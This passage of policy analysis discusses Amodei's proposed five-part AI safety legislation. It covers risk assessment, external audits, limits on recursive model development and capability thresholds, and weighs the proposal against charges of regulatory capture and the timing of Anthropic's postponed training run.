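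In his second essay, Amodei argues that legislation should follow Anthropic's voluntary measures, which he describes as first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time. His proposed legislation has five parts. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, including those they were still training. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test and audit the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The law would also limit how quickly a lab could use a new model to build its successor. Finally, it would bar developers from training or deploying models that reached certain thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

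The last part would put into law something close to the promise that Anthropic withdrew in February because its competitors were not bound by it. An American law would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, removing much of the disadvantage of stopping. Because the law would not cover Chinese labs, Amodei's limit on how far the United States can slow down would remain.

Amodei also wants any federal law to set mainly a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. This makes Sacks's charge of regulatory capture less convincing, because a company seeking lenient rules would usually prefer a federal law that overrode stricter state ones. But large companies can afford audits and evaluators more easily than small ones, so the proposal could still protect the leaders from new competitors, even if offered in good faith.

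Karpf's objection remains valid until such a law exists. The new Congress takes office in January, about when Anthropic is due to start its postponed run, so the company will almost certainly have to decide for itself whether to wait longer.
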